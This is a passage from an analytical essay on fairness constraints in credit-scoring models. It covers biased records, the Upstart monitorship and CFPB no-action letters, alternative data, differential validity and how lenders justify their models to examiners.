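Two of the three datasets concern credit and the third concerns income. In all 12 credit audits, the fairer alternative approved a larger share of defaulters on fresh data than the existing model did, which broke one of the limits meant to protect the lender. In one audit of German borrowers, the share rose from 34% to 62%. The researchers had fitted the alternatives to the audit data, which covered only about 200 people in the German case, so it isn't surprising that the models did worse on other people. Many of the alternatives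 also rejected fewer good borrowers, and a lender might prefer some of them for that reason. Still, the audits are better evidence that fairer models are easy to find than that lenders can adopt them without approving more defaulters.

### When the records are biased

So far, accuracy has been measured against the lender's records. If those records are wrong, a fairness constraint can lower a model's measured accuracy while bringing its predictions closer to the truth.

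Suppose a lender has two groups of 100 similar applicants, and 60 in each group would repay. The lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, so it should approve everyone. But its records are missing half the repayers in the second group, which leaves 30 repayers among 70 people, or 43%. If a model trained on these records can tell the groups apart, even indirectly, it will reject everyone in the second group, including the 60 who would have repaid.

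Now suppose the lender must approve the same share of creditworthy people in both groups. The model can't distinguish between people in the same group, so the lender has to approve both groups or reject both. In the table, an error is either a rejected applicant who would have repaid or an approved applicant who defaults.

| Decision | Errors in the records (170 people) | Actual errors (200 people) |
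|---|---|---|
| Approve only the first group | 70 | 100 |
| Approve both groups | 80 | 80 |
| Reject both groups | 90 | 120 |

Without the requirement, the lender picks the first row, which has the fewest recorded errors. The requirement leads it to pick the second, which raises recorded errors from 70 to 80 but lowers actual errors from 100 to 80. The people missing from the records distort the group's repayment rate. If they are missing at random, though, they don't distort the requirement, because a model that approves half of the repayers in the records probably approves about half of all repayers.

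*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proved a more general version of this result for records that leave out members of a disadvantaged group or wrongly mark some of them as bad risks. Under certain conditions, a lender that trains a model on such records, but requires it to approve creditworthy people at the same rate in each group, will recover the model that is most accurate for the true population. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the proof to many more kinds of data and models.

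The conditions are demanding. The model that is truly the most accurate must itself satisfy the fairness requirement. If creditworthy people in the second group are harder to identify, forcing the approval rates to match will reduce real accuracy. The bias also has to be moderate. In the example, the unconstrained lender wrongly rejects the second group once more than a third of that group's repayers are missing. But if more than two-thirds are missing, rejecting both groups produces fewer recorded errors than approving both, so the constrained lender wrongly rejects the first group too.

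### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

It is hard to believe that people are missing at random from lending data, since they are often missing because a lender rejected them. The lender turned down the applicants its old model rated riskiest, so it never learned which of them would have repaid. Upstart's training data, for example, covered only loans that the company had approved and borrowers had accepted. As Relman Colfax noted, if an earlier model wrongly rejected good borrowers, its mistakes don't appear in such data. Accuracy measured on that data therefore doesn't count a fairer model's correct decisions to approve those borrowers.

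A fairness constraint can make a lender approve some people it would otherwise have rejected. The lender then learns whether they repay and can use that information in its next model. Tests on old records won't show this benefit. But the lender may also find that its old model was right about these people, and lose money when they default.

Assumptions about rejected applicants can also change how a study's results should be interpreted. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of model on US mortgage data from 2021. The most accurate, a random forest, had a 24-point gap between white and Black applicants on the paper's measure of equal opportunity. Logistic regression was also among the more accurate models, and its gap was only 6 points. A lender could seemingly become much fairer, with little loss of accuracy, by choosing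 a different kind of model.

However, the mortgage data recorded whether lenders approved each application, not whether borrowers repaid. Samad and colleagues assumed that every approved borrower would repay and every rejected applicant would default. "Accuracy" in this study therefore means agreement with lenders' past decisions, and a model would score as less accurate if it correctly approved someone a lender had unfairly rejected. The study shows that the choice of model can greatly change the size of the gap, but we can't use it to determine how much closing the gap would reduce accuracy in predicting repayment.

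### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public record of a lender facing these problems comes from Upstart. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, published a report on lenders that use information about education, concluding that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. Several senators wrote to the company, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, also took up the issue. In December 2020 Upstart and the two groups agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, at Upstart's expense.

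By then Upstart had already changed how it used education. It had switched from grouping colleges by their incoming students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' earnings. It also adjusted the earnings figures for what it called minority-serving institutions, which it defined as colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. Upstart now compares each of these colleges with the average for such colleges. If a college's graduates earn 10% more than that average, the model treats them as earning 10% more than the average for other colleges.

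The monitor found no single variable likely to be a proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, though its tests couldn't rule out combinations of variables that were. It found a substantial approval gap for Black applicants, whose AIR was below 0.90 in the first quarter of 2021 and again a year later. Women had lower approval rates than men in both periods, and Hispanic applicants had lower rates than white applicants in the later one, but these ratios were above 0.90. The differences in interest rates were too small to trigger a search for alternatives.

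The gap for Black applicants did trigger a search for a fairer model. The monitor tried many combinations of variables and settings, and discarded most of the resulting models because they were too inaccurate or no fairer. The table compares Upstart's existing model with the two that the monitor reported on in detail, Model 2 and Model 4. The error score is Upstart's confidential measure, which combines errors in predicting default and early repayment.

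| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| AIR for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Loans that borrowers accept | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | Down 3.6% | Down 12.2% |

If we put these profit figures into the break-even formula and ignore fixed costs, Upstart's banks and investors would need about 3.7% more applications of the same value to make up for the profit lost under Model 2, and about 14% more under Model 4. Upstart would gain immediately under either model, because it earns a fee on every accepted loan. This complicates the argument about permission, because a model that reassures a regulator may put off the banks and investors who would bear the loss, and they can also block loans by withdrawing their funding.

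The profit estimates are probably too pessimistic. They are calculated as if the existing model's predictions were exactly right, so almost any departure from those predictions looks like a mistake. But the existing model overestimated defaults, and some of the people it rejected would have been profitable customers. Relman Colfax therefore gave less weight to these estimates than to its tests of the error score.

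#### How much worse is too much?

The parties' dispute over accuracy was about how to judge this error score. To test a model, Upstart divides its past loans into several parts, trains the model on all but one, and measures the error on the part it left out. It repeats this until it has tested on every part. Scores vary from part to part, so the average is uncertain. Using five parts, Relman Colfax calculated a standard error of 10 points, which means the true average had about a 68% chance of being within 10 points of the measured one. It was willing to accept any fairer model whose average fell in that range, which included Model 2 but not Model 4.

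Upstart instead tests both models on the same parts and measures the difference between their scores on each part. Suppose the existing model scores 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five parts, where lower is better. Its average is 500, with a standard error of about 7. A fairer model scores 485, 495, 505, 515 and 525. Its average of 505 is within 7 points of 500, so the monitor would accept it, but Upstart would reject it because it scored 5 points worse on every part.

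Upstart has a strong statistical case. The scores vary mostly because some batches of loans are harder to predict than others, which affects both models equally, so the variation is little evidence of which model is better. The monitor's range also depends on how many comparisons are tested. When Relman Colfax allowed for the 15 or more that Upstart normally makes, the range shrank from 10 points to about 5, although Relman Colfax thought this was probably too narrow. Model 2, at 4.8 points, would only just have passed, even though neither the model nor the business's needs had changed. A 3.6% fall in profit might also persuade some of Upstart's investors to put their money elsewhere.

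The monitor's best argument is that a real difference can be too small to matter. Under the official commentary on US lending rules, a less harmful method must "reasonably" achieve the business need as well, but it needn't perform identically. To see whether small differences last, Relman Colfax trained a simpler model on Upstart's older loans, along with a fairer alternative. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter, where it did better on two of the five parts. This is only one quarter's data, and the monitor had used some later loans when deciding which variables to remove, so the result is suggestive at best. But Model 2 was as good as Upstart's existing model at identifying people who would default. Some other lenders accept larger drops in accuracy, such as 5% in KS, because they wouldn't rebuild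 a model over a decline of that size.

Upstart seems to be right about how to measure the difference between models, and the monitor seems to be right that the next question is whether the loss is large enough to justify keeping a disparity. A paired test can show that one model is worse, but it can't answer that question. The parties needed to agree on a tolerable loss, in money or defaults, before they saw the candidate models. That limit would also have stayed the same however many tests Upstart ran.

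The disagreement never led to a decision about a live model, because Upstart updated its system before the monitor had finished testing Model 2. The company adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, and it tests for disparities before every update. It also plans to use its newer search method for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90 if the model overestimates a protected group's risk of default. Upstart says its stricter standard for accuracy still allows substantial improvements in fairness, though Relman Colfax hasn't verified this.

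Upstart also suggested a way to avoid the dispute. US law allows special purpose credit programmes, in which a lender offers better terms to a disadvantaged group that would otherwise struggle to get credit. Upstart proposed a programme that would use applicants' neighbourhoods to offer some groups lower interest rates, and each lending partner could choose whether to take part. Meursault and colleagues had suggested the same kind of programme as a possible legal way to use separate cutoffs. The monitor and the two advocacy groups took no position on the merits of Upstart's plan but declined to endorse it. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the question of accuracy unresolved.

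## Alternative data: which borrowers it lets lenders approve, and on what conditions

A fairness constraint can't raise the accuracy of the best model a lender could build from a given set of inputs, but new inputs can. Upstart's model, for example, uses applicants' education and employment history as well as their credit files. Lenders call this kind of background information alternative data, a term that also covers rent, phone bills and bank account transactions. If a lender persuades a regulator to allow such data by accepting a fairness constraint, the data may raise the model's accuracy by more than the constraint lowers it.

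### Why lenders refuse people who would repay

According to the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* (2019), about 26 million Americans have no credit history at all. Another 19 million have a history that is too old or too thin for most scoring models. Many more have a score from which lenders can learn little, and lenders may refuse them for that reason alone.

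Suppose that 80 out of 100 applicants with short credit histories would repay, and that a lender needs at least a 90% chance of repayment to make money. If the lender's score is high for 60 of the 80 repayers and 10 of the 20 defaulters, only 60 of the 70 high scorers would repay. That is 86%, so the lender turns down all 100 applicants. Now suppose a better score for the same applicants is high for the same 60 repayers but only 5 of the defaulters. Then 60 of the 65 high scorers would repay, or about 92%, so the lender approves all 65.

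Noise doesn't always hurt applicants. If 95 of the 100 would repay, the lender could approve everybody without looking at a score. Noise hurts most when the average member of a group falls short of the lender's standard, because the better borrowers then can't show that they are better. Noise also gives some people scores that are too high, and they may get loans they can't repay.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured the problem using the anonymised credit records of 50 million Americans. To include rejected mortgage applicants, they checked whether those people defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. A widely used credit score predicted default less well for minority and low-income applicants, with an AUC 7–9% lower than for other applicants. If the AUC for other applicants were 0.85, theirs would be about 0.78.

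The scoring model might be less accurate for minority borrowers because it learned mostly from other people, or because their credit files contain less information. To find out, Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, and also tried giving the disadvantaged groups more weight in training. Neither change did much to close the gap in accuracy, either with an older kind of model or with machine learning models that used hundreds of variables. Differences in the files, such as having few loans, a short history or a past default, explained about half of the gap.

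The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no default on file. Blattner and Nelson suggest that some groups' defaults may reach the credit bureaus less consistently, and may be harder to predict in the first place. If they are harder to predict, new data might not close the whole gap.

Blattner and Nelson also estimated how better information would affect approvals. To do this, they studied borrowers who only just get approved. They found some in the periods before bank examiners check how well a bank serves its local community, when banks lend more freely. These extra borrowers should default more often than the bank's average borrower if its screening works, and at the same rate if the screening is useless. Using this and other evidence, they estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. Making the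 scores equally precise would shrink the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional minority approvals would come from rejecting fewer people whom it made economic sense to approve.

These figures come from a simplified model of the mortgage market that leaves out how lenders set interest rates. They also assume that the difference in precision disappears entirely, which no single new source of data is likely to achieve. Still, they suggest that the possible gain is large. It could also grow over time, because approved borrowers can build up the credit history that a refusal would have kept them from building.

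### Better models with the same data

The evidence suggests that machine learning is unlikely to solve the problem without new data. The Philadelphia Fed found that more advanced models improved predictions both inside and outside poorer neighbourhoods but left the gap between them in place. It also cites *Predictably Unequal?*, a study of US mortgages by Fuster and colleagues, which found that Black and Hispanic borrowers benefited less than white borrowers from more sophisticated models. *Fair Models in Credit* (Kim, Lessmann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same research as showing that machine learning can widen the differences in interest rates between groups.

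One reason is that a better model can find only the patterns that are in the files, so people with full files gain the most. Another is that a more flexible model separates people who used to look alike. Suppose an old model gives everyone in some category a 10% chance of default, and a lender approves them all. A new model correctly splits them into people with a 5% chance and people with a 20% chance, and the lender stops approving the riskier group. If 30% of the white applicants and 50% of the Black applicants are in that group, the new model creates a gap in approval rates where there was none, even if it has no information about race.

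A flexible model may also infer people's race or sex indirectly. Kim and colleagues describe how combinations of ordinary variables can stand in for a protected characteristic even when no single variable does. An examiner who looks at one variable at a time could easily miss this.

### What the new data can show

Kim and colleagues review studies in which many kinds of alternative data helped predict default. Activity in a borrower's current account improved predictions of default, and spending, savings and debt payments helped predict who would fall behind on a credit card. Grocery purchases also predicted card repayment, while web browsing habits and the number and length of phone calls predicted repayment of other kinds of credit. *Invisible Primes* (2022), by Di Maggio and colleagues, found that alternative data can identify good risks among borrowers whom lenders class as subprime,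 or high-risk.

A gatekeeper considers more than how well data predict default. A bank account shows whether someone has money left after paying the bills, which is close to what a lender needs to know. A phone's screen resolution may also predict default, but its use is much harder to explain to a regulator or to the person refused a loan. The CFPB similarly noted in 2017 that some alternative data are less closely tied to a person's financial conduct.

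Customers also control access to much of this information, since it belongs to them. Under European and British rules that took effect in 2018, people can authorise their bank to share their payment data with other companies. A lender with no previous relationship to an applicant can therefore see years of transactions, but only if the applicant agrees. The rules are a small example of a constraint that opens access, because banks would otherwise have had little reason to give the data to a competitor.

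More data can also make unfairness harder to spot. Kim and colleagues studied more than 100,000 small unsecured loans from a Spanish lending platform, with data on bank transactions, web browsers and devices as well as credit bureau records. Models that looked fair overall could be unfair to people with particular combinations of characteristics, such as sex, age and marital status. Being a single parent or having several children also made a difference, although anti-discrimination laws often don't cover either. A lender that tests for race, sex and age separately may therefore honestly assure a regulator that its model is fair and still miss the people the model treats worst.

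### The no-action letters to Upstart

Upstart opened its lending platform in 2014. In September 2017 it became the first company to receive a no-action letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In the letter, CFPB staff said they had no present intention of recommending enforcement or supervisory action against Upstart over how ECOA applied to its model. The letter covered only the model described in Upstart's application and didn't endorse any of the model's variables.

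Companies could apply for a letter if their product might substantially benefit consumers and it was substantially unclear how the law applied. Both conditions seem to have held. When Upstart applied for a second letter in 2020, it explained that regulators expected lenders to test for disparate impact but hadn't said what results would be a problem for a model that used machine learning and alternative data. A lender could test thoroughly and still not know whether it was at legal risk.

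In return for the first letter, Upstart agreed to a compliance plan. It had to analyse and address risks to consumers, and report to the bureau on its applications, its decisions and the effects of its model on people with poor access to credit. It also had to compare its model with a traditional one and answer two main questions:

- Did its model expand access to credit, both overall and for particular groups?
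- Did its model produce larger disparities by race, ethnicity, sex or age, and if so, did people with the same predicted risk actually default at the same rate?

The conditions the bureau made public concern testing and reporting, and none removes an input from the model. In the break-even formula, they probably raised the fixed cost *K* and left *t*, the share of performance lost, close to zero. Upstart's monitor later proposed a very different arrangement, in which investors would have earned less on every loan.

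#### What the bureau published

In 2019 the CFPB published some of Upstart's results, with the company's agreement. They compare how many applicants each model would approve.

| Applicants | Approvals compared with the traditional model |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 27% more |
| Credit scores of 620 to 660 ("near prime") | About twice as many |
| Under 25 years old | 32% more |
| Incomes under $50,000 | 13% more |
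| Each race, ethnicity and sex tested | 23–29% more |

The average annual percentage rate (APR) on approved loans, which is their yearly cost including fees, was also 16% lower than under the traditional model. In its application for the second letter, Upstart reported the same 27% increase in approvals for 2018, with an average APR 3.57 percentage points lower. For 2019, it reported 44% more approvals and an average APR 4.79 points lower.

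The last row of the table shows that every group did better, but the gaps between groups may have stayed much the same. Suppose a traditional model approves 25% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, for an adverse impact ratio of 0.80. If both rates rise by 27%, they become about 32% and 25%. The ratio is still 0.80, but the gap has grown from 5 percentage points to more than 6, so whether this counts as progress depends on the measure.

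It may also explain an apparent conflict between two findings. Upstart's tests compared its disparities with the traditional model's and found none that needed further analysis under the plan. Its independent monitor later found an approval gap for Black applicants large enough to trigger a search for a fairer model. The monitor tested a later version and compared the ratio of approval rates with a fixed threshold. A lender can show that its new model is no worse than an old one even if both leave a large gap.

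#### How much the results prove

Upstart ran the simulations itself, and the CFPB said it hadn't replicated them. The traditional model was also hypothetical. Upstart built it from its own approximation of the credit score variables that simple lending models use, plus a few others such as income, loan amount and debt relative to income. A real bank might have had a better model, which would make Upstart's advantage smaller. Upstart says it also approved significantly more applicants than three large banks would have at the same loss rate, but it again relied on its own reconstruction of the banks' models and its own pool of applicants.

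The results also don't show that alternative data made the difference. Upstart's model used both new data and machine learning, while the traditional model used neither, so the 27% is their combined effect. Separating them would have required at least one more comparison, such as with a machine learning model trained only on credit files. Blattner and Nelson's work suggests that the data matter more for people with thin files, but that evidence is about credit scores in the mortgage market, not Upstart.

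Approval is also only part of what matters to borrowers. Upstart says that people who don't default on its loans raise their credit scores by an average of almost 15 points after 36 monthly payments. That average excludes people who default, who are the most likely to regret borrowing. Losses on some pools of Upstart's loans were about half of what a credit rating agency had predicted, which is more reassuring. But a full assessment of how the loans affect borrowers would compare everyone the new model approved with similar people who didn't get a loan.

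The largest gap in the evidence for the permission argument is that nobody measured the letter's effect. The 27% comes from comparing two models, and Upstart had already been using its own kind of model for three years when the letter arrived. The letter reduced the risk that a federal regulator would later object, but it didn't open a closed market the way ETOPS opened the Atlantic to twin-engine airliners. Reducing that risk could have helped Upstart grow, especially since banks review its legal compliance before joining its platform, but there is no way to tell from the published figures by how much.

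#### How the arrangement ended

The second letter, issued in November 2020, came with stricter conditions. Upstart had to test its model periodically for adverse impact and for accuracy in each group, sometimes testing single variables or sets of variables as well, and send the bureau the results. The letter ended in June 2022 at Upstart's request (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, *Modernizing Fair Lending*, 2024).

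By then, Upstart presumably thought the protection no longer justified the conditions. One likely drawback was delay. Upstart had released nine major versions of its model and many minor ones between 2014 and 2020, and the model had more than 800 variables. A company that changes its model this often has good reason to dislike a permission that requires it to keep the regulator informed about the model. Aviation regulators had an easier job, since an engine design stays the same for years while its safety record accumulates.

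Other lenders also learned less from the experiment than they could have because, as Caro and colleagues point out, the methods and detailed results of Upstart's fair lending tests weren't public. As of 2024, Upstart was the only company to have received a letter of this kind under ECOA, and when the letter ended, the legal status of its education data was still unsettled. Another lender with the same idea would have had to start again. Caro and colleagues want the bureau to issue more of these letters and specify which tests a lender must pass, though some senators objected in 2020 that such letters make Black and Latino borrowers unwilling test subjects.

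### How a fairness test can keep useful data out

Caro and colleagues think the usual way of measuring fairness has discouraged lenders from using better data. Regulators and courts mostly look at outcomes, such as approval rates and interest rates, and pay much less attention to gaps in accuracy between groups, known as differential validity. To measure these gaps, Caro and colleagues calculate what share of the people in each group who would repay a loan are approved.

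The main illustration is a lender that uses an accurate score for one group and tosses a coin for the other. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in the first group would repay, and 40 out of 100 in the second. With the accurate score, the lender approves exactly the 50 people in the first group who would repay. With the coin, it also approves 50 people in the second group, but only 20 of them will repay. The adverse impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even though the lender has refused half of the second group's good borrowers and given loans to 30 people who will default.

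Now the lender finds data that work equally well for the second group. It approves only the 40 people who would repay, so twice as many good borrowers get loans and nobody ends up with a debt they can't pay. But the adverse impact ratio has fallen to 0.80, so a compliance officer who watches only that number will see a new problem.

Caro and colleagues think that several kinds of real data could have this effect. A record of paying utility bills can help someone who has never had a loan, but Black households fall behind on these bills more often, arguably because of unreliable energy supplies and poor infrastructure. Payday loans are small, expensive loans that people repay out of their next wages. Taking one out predicts default and correlates strongly with race. In 2024, at least two of the three large US credit bureaus were starting to include payday loan records, which could make scores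 more accurate while widening the gap between white and non-white applicants.

Under the law, a lender that uses such data can defend a disparity by showing that its model meets a legitimate need. The coin in the example could never be a less discriminatory alternative, because it is useless for predicting repayment. But a lender has to decide whether to use the data before it knows whether a regulator will accept its defence. If this uncertainty deters lenders, a clearer rule or a no-action letter might help as much as a new definition of fairness.

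#### A simulation of 81 variables

To show how a different rule would work, Caro and colleagues simulated a lender considering 81 new variables, one at a time. They created 500,000 imaginary people, 10% of them in a minority group. Each person's chance of default depends on two hidden factors. The lender's existing model uses a noisy measurement of the first factor, and each new variable adds a noisy measurement of the second. The second factor's average and spread in each group differ from one variable to the next. For each variable, the lender trains one model with the variable and one without it on half of the people, then approves anyone in the other half whose predicted chance of default is below 10%.

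Caro and colleagues then plotted how each variable changed two gaps, one in approval rates and one in the share of good borrowers approved. They drew two rules on the plot. The first admits a variable only if it doesn't widen the approval gap. The second lets the approval gap widen by up to 0.49 percentage points for every point by which the variable improves the minority group's relative validity. Among variables that improve relative validity, the second rule admits all those the first one does and some others. The number of additional variables depends on how much widening the rule allows per point of improvement, which Caro and colleagues would leave to the regulator.

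They give full figures for one of the 81 variables.

| | Without the new variable | With the new variable |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants approved | 49.4% | 43.3% |
| Majority applicants approved | 55.2% | 53.4% |
| Minority applicants approved, among those who would repay | 49.5% | 87.3% |
| Majority applicants approved, among those who would repay | 56.2% | 58.9% |

This variable would be suspect under the first rule because it widens the approval gap from 5.8 to 10.1 percentage points. It would easily pass the second, because good borrowers in the minority group gain 35.1 points relative to the majority. That gain would justify widening the approval gap by about 17 points, and the gap widens by only 4.3.

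However, this result depends on how the gap is measured. Before the change, good borrowers in the minority group were 6.7 points less likely than those in the majority to get a loan. Afterwards they were 28.4 points more likely. The plot shows the whole swing as an improvement, but the formal version of the rule in the paper's appendix uses the size of the gap regardless of which group it favours. By that measure both gaps have grown, and a regulator who set the limit at the lender's existing level would have to refuse the variable. Most people would probably want to allow it, since good borrowers in both groups do better. But a regulator would first have to decide whether a large gap in the minority's favour is a success, a new disparity or something in between.

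We also can't use the simulation to estimate how many useful variables the current approach excludes in practice, because the share of variables on either side of a line mostly reflects the settings. In the published code, the second factor has ten times the weight of the first in determining whether minority borrowers default, but only a hundredth of the weight for everyone else. Each of the 81 variables therefore contains a lot of information about the minority group and hardly any about the majority. The settings also imply that about 4% of the majority would default, compared with 46% to 85% of the minority, depending on the version. No real lending market looks like this. The simulation does show that the two goals can conflict, and it gives a regulator a way to trade one off against the other.

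A year later, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, still argued for measuring accuracy by group but dropped the simulation results and left balancing the two goals to future work. Another working paper, *The Arity of Disparity*, proposes balancing them when a lender searches for less discriminatory alternatives.

#### Finding out who would have repaid

A rule based on validity, unlike one based on approvals, requires an estimate of how many rejected applicants would have repaid. Caro and colleagues suggest several ways to make one. A regulator could look at how rejected applicants handled other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did, or at whether they repaid a competing lender that approved them. The most reliable method is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the lender would normally reject and see whether they repay.

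Random approvals would cost the lender money, and some borrowers would default on loans they shouldn't have had. Caro and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep these defaults off people's credit records. The lender would get data its competitors lack, which might help it recover the cost.

### Which constraints open access to data

Suppose a lender wants to add a year of bank-account records to its model. The records would help it find good borrowers with little credit history, but they also correlate with race, because account balances reflect wealth, which differs by race. What the lender can do depends heavily on how the regulator wrote the rule.

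If the rule bans any input that correlates with race, the lender can't use the records at all, however accurate they are. That rule would be easy to check but would also exclude much of an ordinary credit file. A rule that sets a minimum adverse impact ratio would let the lender use the records only if approval rates across groups stayed close enough. The lender might then have to drop the most informative parts of the data. A softer rule, under which a low ratio only triggers a search for a fairer model, would restrict the lender less. In Caro and colleagues' worked example, adding the variable lowers the ratio from 0.89 to 0.81, so a lender with a trigger of 0.90 would have to search both before and after adding it, and one with a trigger of 0.80 wouldn't have to search at all.

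A requirement to predict well for every group would give the lender a reason to use the records, since thin files are a large part of why predictions are worse for some people. A duty to test and report, like the one in Upstart's letters, would let the lender use the records straight away and would produce evidence about their effects. But this duty protects borrowers only if someone at the agency reads the reports and is willing to act on them.

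All of these are fairness constraints and might cost the lender similar amounts to comply with, but only some would let it use more data. A regulator could also combine them. It could allow bank-account records if the lender reports its accuracy for each group, while still banning a few inputs that the regulator finds objectionable whatever they predict. Upstart's second letter came closest to this approach, but a lender has reason to seek such a letter only if it faces legal risk without one. The CFPB's April 2026 rule, under which ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact, removes much of that reason if it survives in court.

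## Regulatory defensibility: what examiners, courts and explanations demand of a lender

Few lenders will hold a no-action letter like Upstart's. Most build a model first and justify it later, when an examiner or a court asks. Regulatory defensibility is a lender's ability to give that justification, and if the permission argument is right, it is what lenders get when they pay for fairness work.

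Black and colleagues give the best account of how lenders approach compliance. They interviewed 35 people from dozens of organisations, but none from a small lender or a state regulator. People may overstate the quality of their own compliance work, but many of the interviewees were critical of theirs, which makes the account more credible.

### From first draft to approval

When a bank has a new model for approving personal loans, its fair lending team might first decide how closely to examine it. A model that approves or prices loans would get the full set of tests, while one that affects customers less directly, such as a forecast of next month's applications, would get a lighter check.

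The team then considers whether each variable has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness, and measures how strongly it correlates with race, sex and other protected characteristics. Some institutions keep colour-coded lists, in which green variables have a clear link to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones can't go into a model.

Teams next test for disparities between groups. Besides the adverse impact ratio, they use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. They also use marginal effects, which show how much an applicant's chance of approval changes with group membership. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) explains that federal agencies have preferred tests that take creditworthiness into account, because courts generally expect a comparison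 of qualified applicants.

Regulators haven't told lenders exactly which test to use, and some lenders choose weak ones. One lawyer's institution compares the default rate its model predicts for each group with that group's past default rate, and treats the model as low risk if the two roughly match. Suppose 6% of white borrowers and 9% of Black borrowers have defaulted in the past, and the bank rejects anyone with more than an 8% chance of default. A model that gave every Black applicant a 9% chance of default would pass this test for that group, and the bank would reject them all.

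If the bank finds a disparity, it looks for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). One engineer's firm sets a budget, builds as many alternative models as the money allows, and uses the search to show that it couldn't have done better. Most firms remove one variable at a time. The team then writes its memo for the regulator, and the business side decides which model to use. Staff who want the fairer model sometimes fall back on moral appeals. One lawyer, for example, would ask colleagues whether they'd want their grandmother to know what the bank was doing.

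#### How much accuracy a lender will give up

Only a few interviewees described firms that would give up 1–2% of performance. Many others said their firms would accept almost no loss, and a former regulator knew of several that accepted none. One adviser had seen modellers turn down an alternative with a KS of 0.49 because the original had 0.50. Another had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

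This strictness is hard to defend on business grounds, because lenders tolerate much larger losses elsewhere. The first adviser pointed out that a lender may let an aging model's performance decline by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining it. A lender that accepts this loss from delayed retraining can presumably accept it in exchange for a smaller gap between groups.

Under the break-even formula, a firm with zero tolerance accepts a constraint only if *t*, the share of performance lost, is zero or negative. It still pays the fixed cost *K* for tests and memos. It evidently expects the paperwork to satisfy the examiner without any change to the model, and it may well be right. One engineer who had also worked as a regulator told Black and colleagues that many institutions "want to have a credible performance of doing the LDA search". Another firm often skips statistical tests for models that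 use ordinary credit data, partly because its lawyer isn't sure what testing would change.

Here the argument's second premise can be true while the fourth is false. The memo gives the examiner assurance, but a memo explaining why the bank kept a disparity may look much the same whether or not the bank searched hard and found nothing better. To find out, an examiner could ask how many models the bank tried and how much accuracy it was willing to lose.

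### Why examiners matter more than courts

The interviewees mostly did this work because of examinations. Bank examiners visit whether or not anyone has complained, and they can order a lender to fix weaknesses before a formal case begins. By contrast, the federal agency that enforces US employment law depends almost entirely on workers filing complaints, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how an employer's algorithm treated other applicants.

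In the usual disparate impact case, as Kumar and colleagues describe it, a rejected borrower has to prove that a specific policy caused a disparity and, if the lender shows a business need, that the lender refused a less discriminatory alternative. Outside mortgages, the borrower usually can't get data on other applicants' race, let alone build a rival credit model. As of 2022, nobody had successfully used disparate impact to challenge traditional credit scores.

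Lawsuits and settlements still have some influence. One lawyer's team used news of other companies' settlements to argue for higher standards at its own company. But another lawyer, whose bank is examined "all the time", worried more about an unpleasant examination than about litigation.

Lenders also seem to do little beyond what examiners check. One engineer said firms mostly test for race and sex because that seems to satisfy regulators, although the law protects other groups too. An adviser who had worked with insurers saw no regular bias testing there and thought only a requirement would produce it. Testing voluntarily can even be risky, since the results might help somebody sue.

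This is good evidence that the gate causes the testing, but it is less clear whether the testing widens what lenders can do. Interviewees described memos for models that a firm wanted to launch despite a disparity, so a good memo may allow some launches that would not otherwise have happened, though nobody has counted how many.

### A method regulators accepted, and others they didn't

A lender can't test for racial disparities without some idea of its applicants' race, and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements ECOA, generally forbids it to ask. Mortgages are the main exception. Lenders may also ask in order to test themselves, if they tell applicants that answering is voluntary, but Kumar and colleagues report that this is very uncommon, perhaps because lenders fear creating evidence against themselves.

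In 2014 the CFPB published a paper on estimating race from names and addresses. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname and adjusts it for the neighbourhood. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and an applicant with that surname lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 40 × 3 to 60 × 1, or two to one, a probability of about 67%.

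The estimate is often wrong about individuals, but lenders could use it without asking anyone's race, and they knew the regulator accepted it. Many people who spoke to Black and colleagues called it the industry standard. Official acceptance made a constraint easier to meet and its results easier to defend. But lenders with an accepted estimate have less reason to collect real data. They still have no comparable method for disability and several other characteristics.

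Official silence, by contrast, discouraged lenders from using the most effective methods for reducing bias. These methods use information about race or sex during training, though the finished model doesn't take it as an input. Many lenders fear that this counts as disparate treatment, so they use weaker methods that they consider legally safe. Black and colleagues think the lenders are wrong about the law, but that won't do much to reassure a compliance officer if the regulator hasn't agreed.

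The fear affects small details of the work. One bank gives its modellers a tool that estimates a model's bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can use it, because a modeller who ran it 150 times might use the results to gradually tune the model to race. Some firms train many models without demographic information and then use that information only to choose among them, a compromise their lawyers are comfortable with. One engineer's firm went further and used adversarial debiasing, which the engineer found far more effective than dropping variables.

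Several interviewees wanted the CFPB to settle such questions, ideally by setting a number for acceptable performance loss. Others had used the lack of guidance to try better methods, which a fixed list might have ruled out. The history of BISG suggests a compromise, in which a regulator announces that it accepts a method but doesn't require it. This protects cautious lenders and leaves others free to find something better.

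### Giving reasons for a refusal

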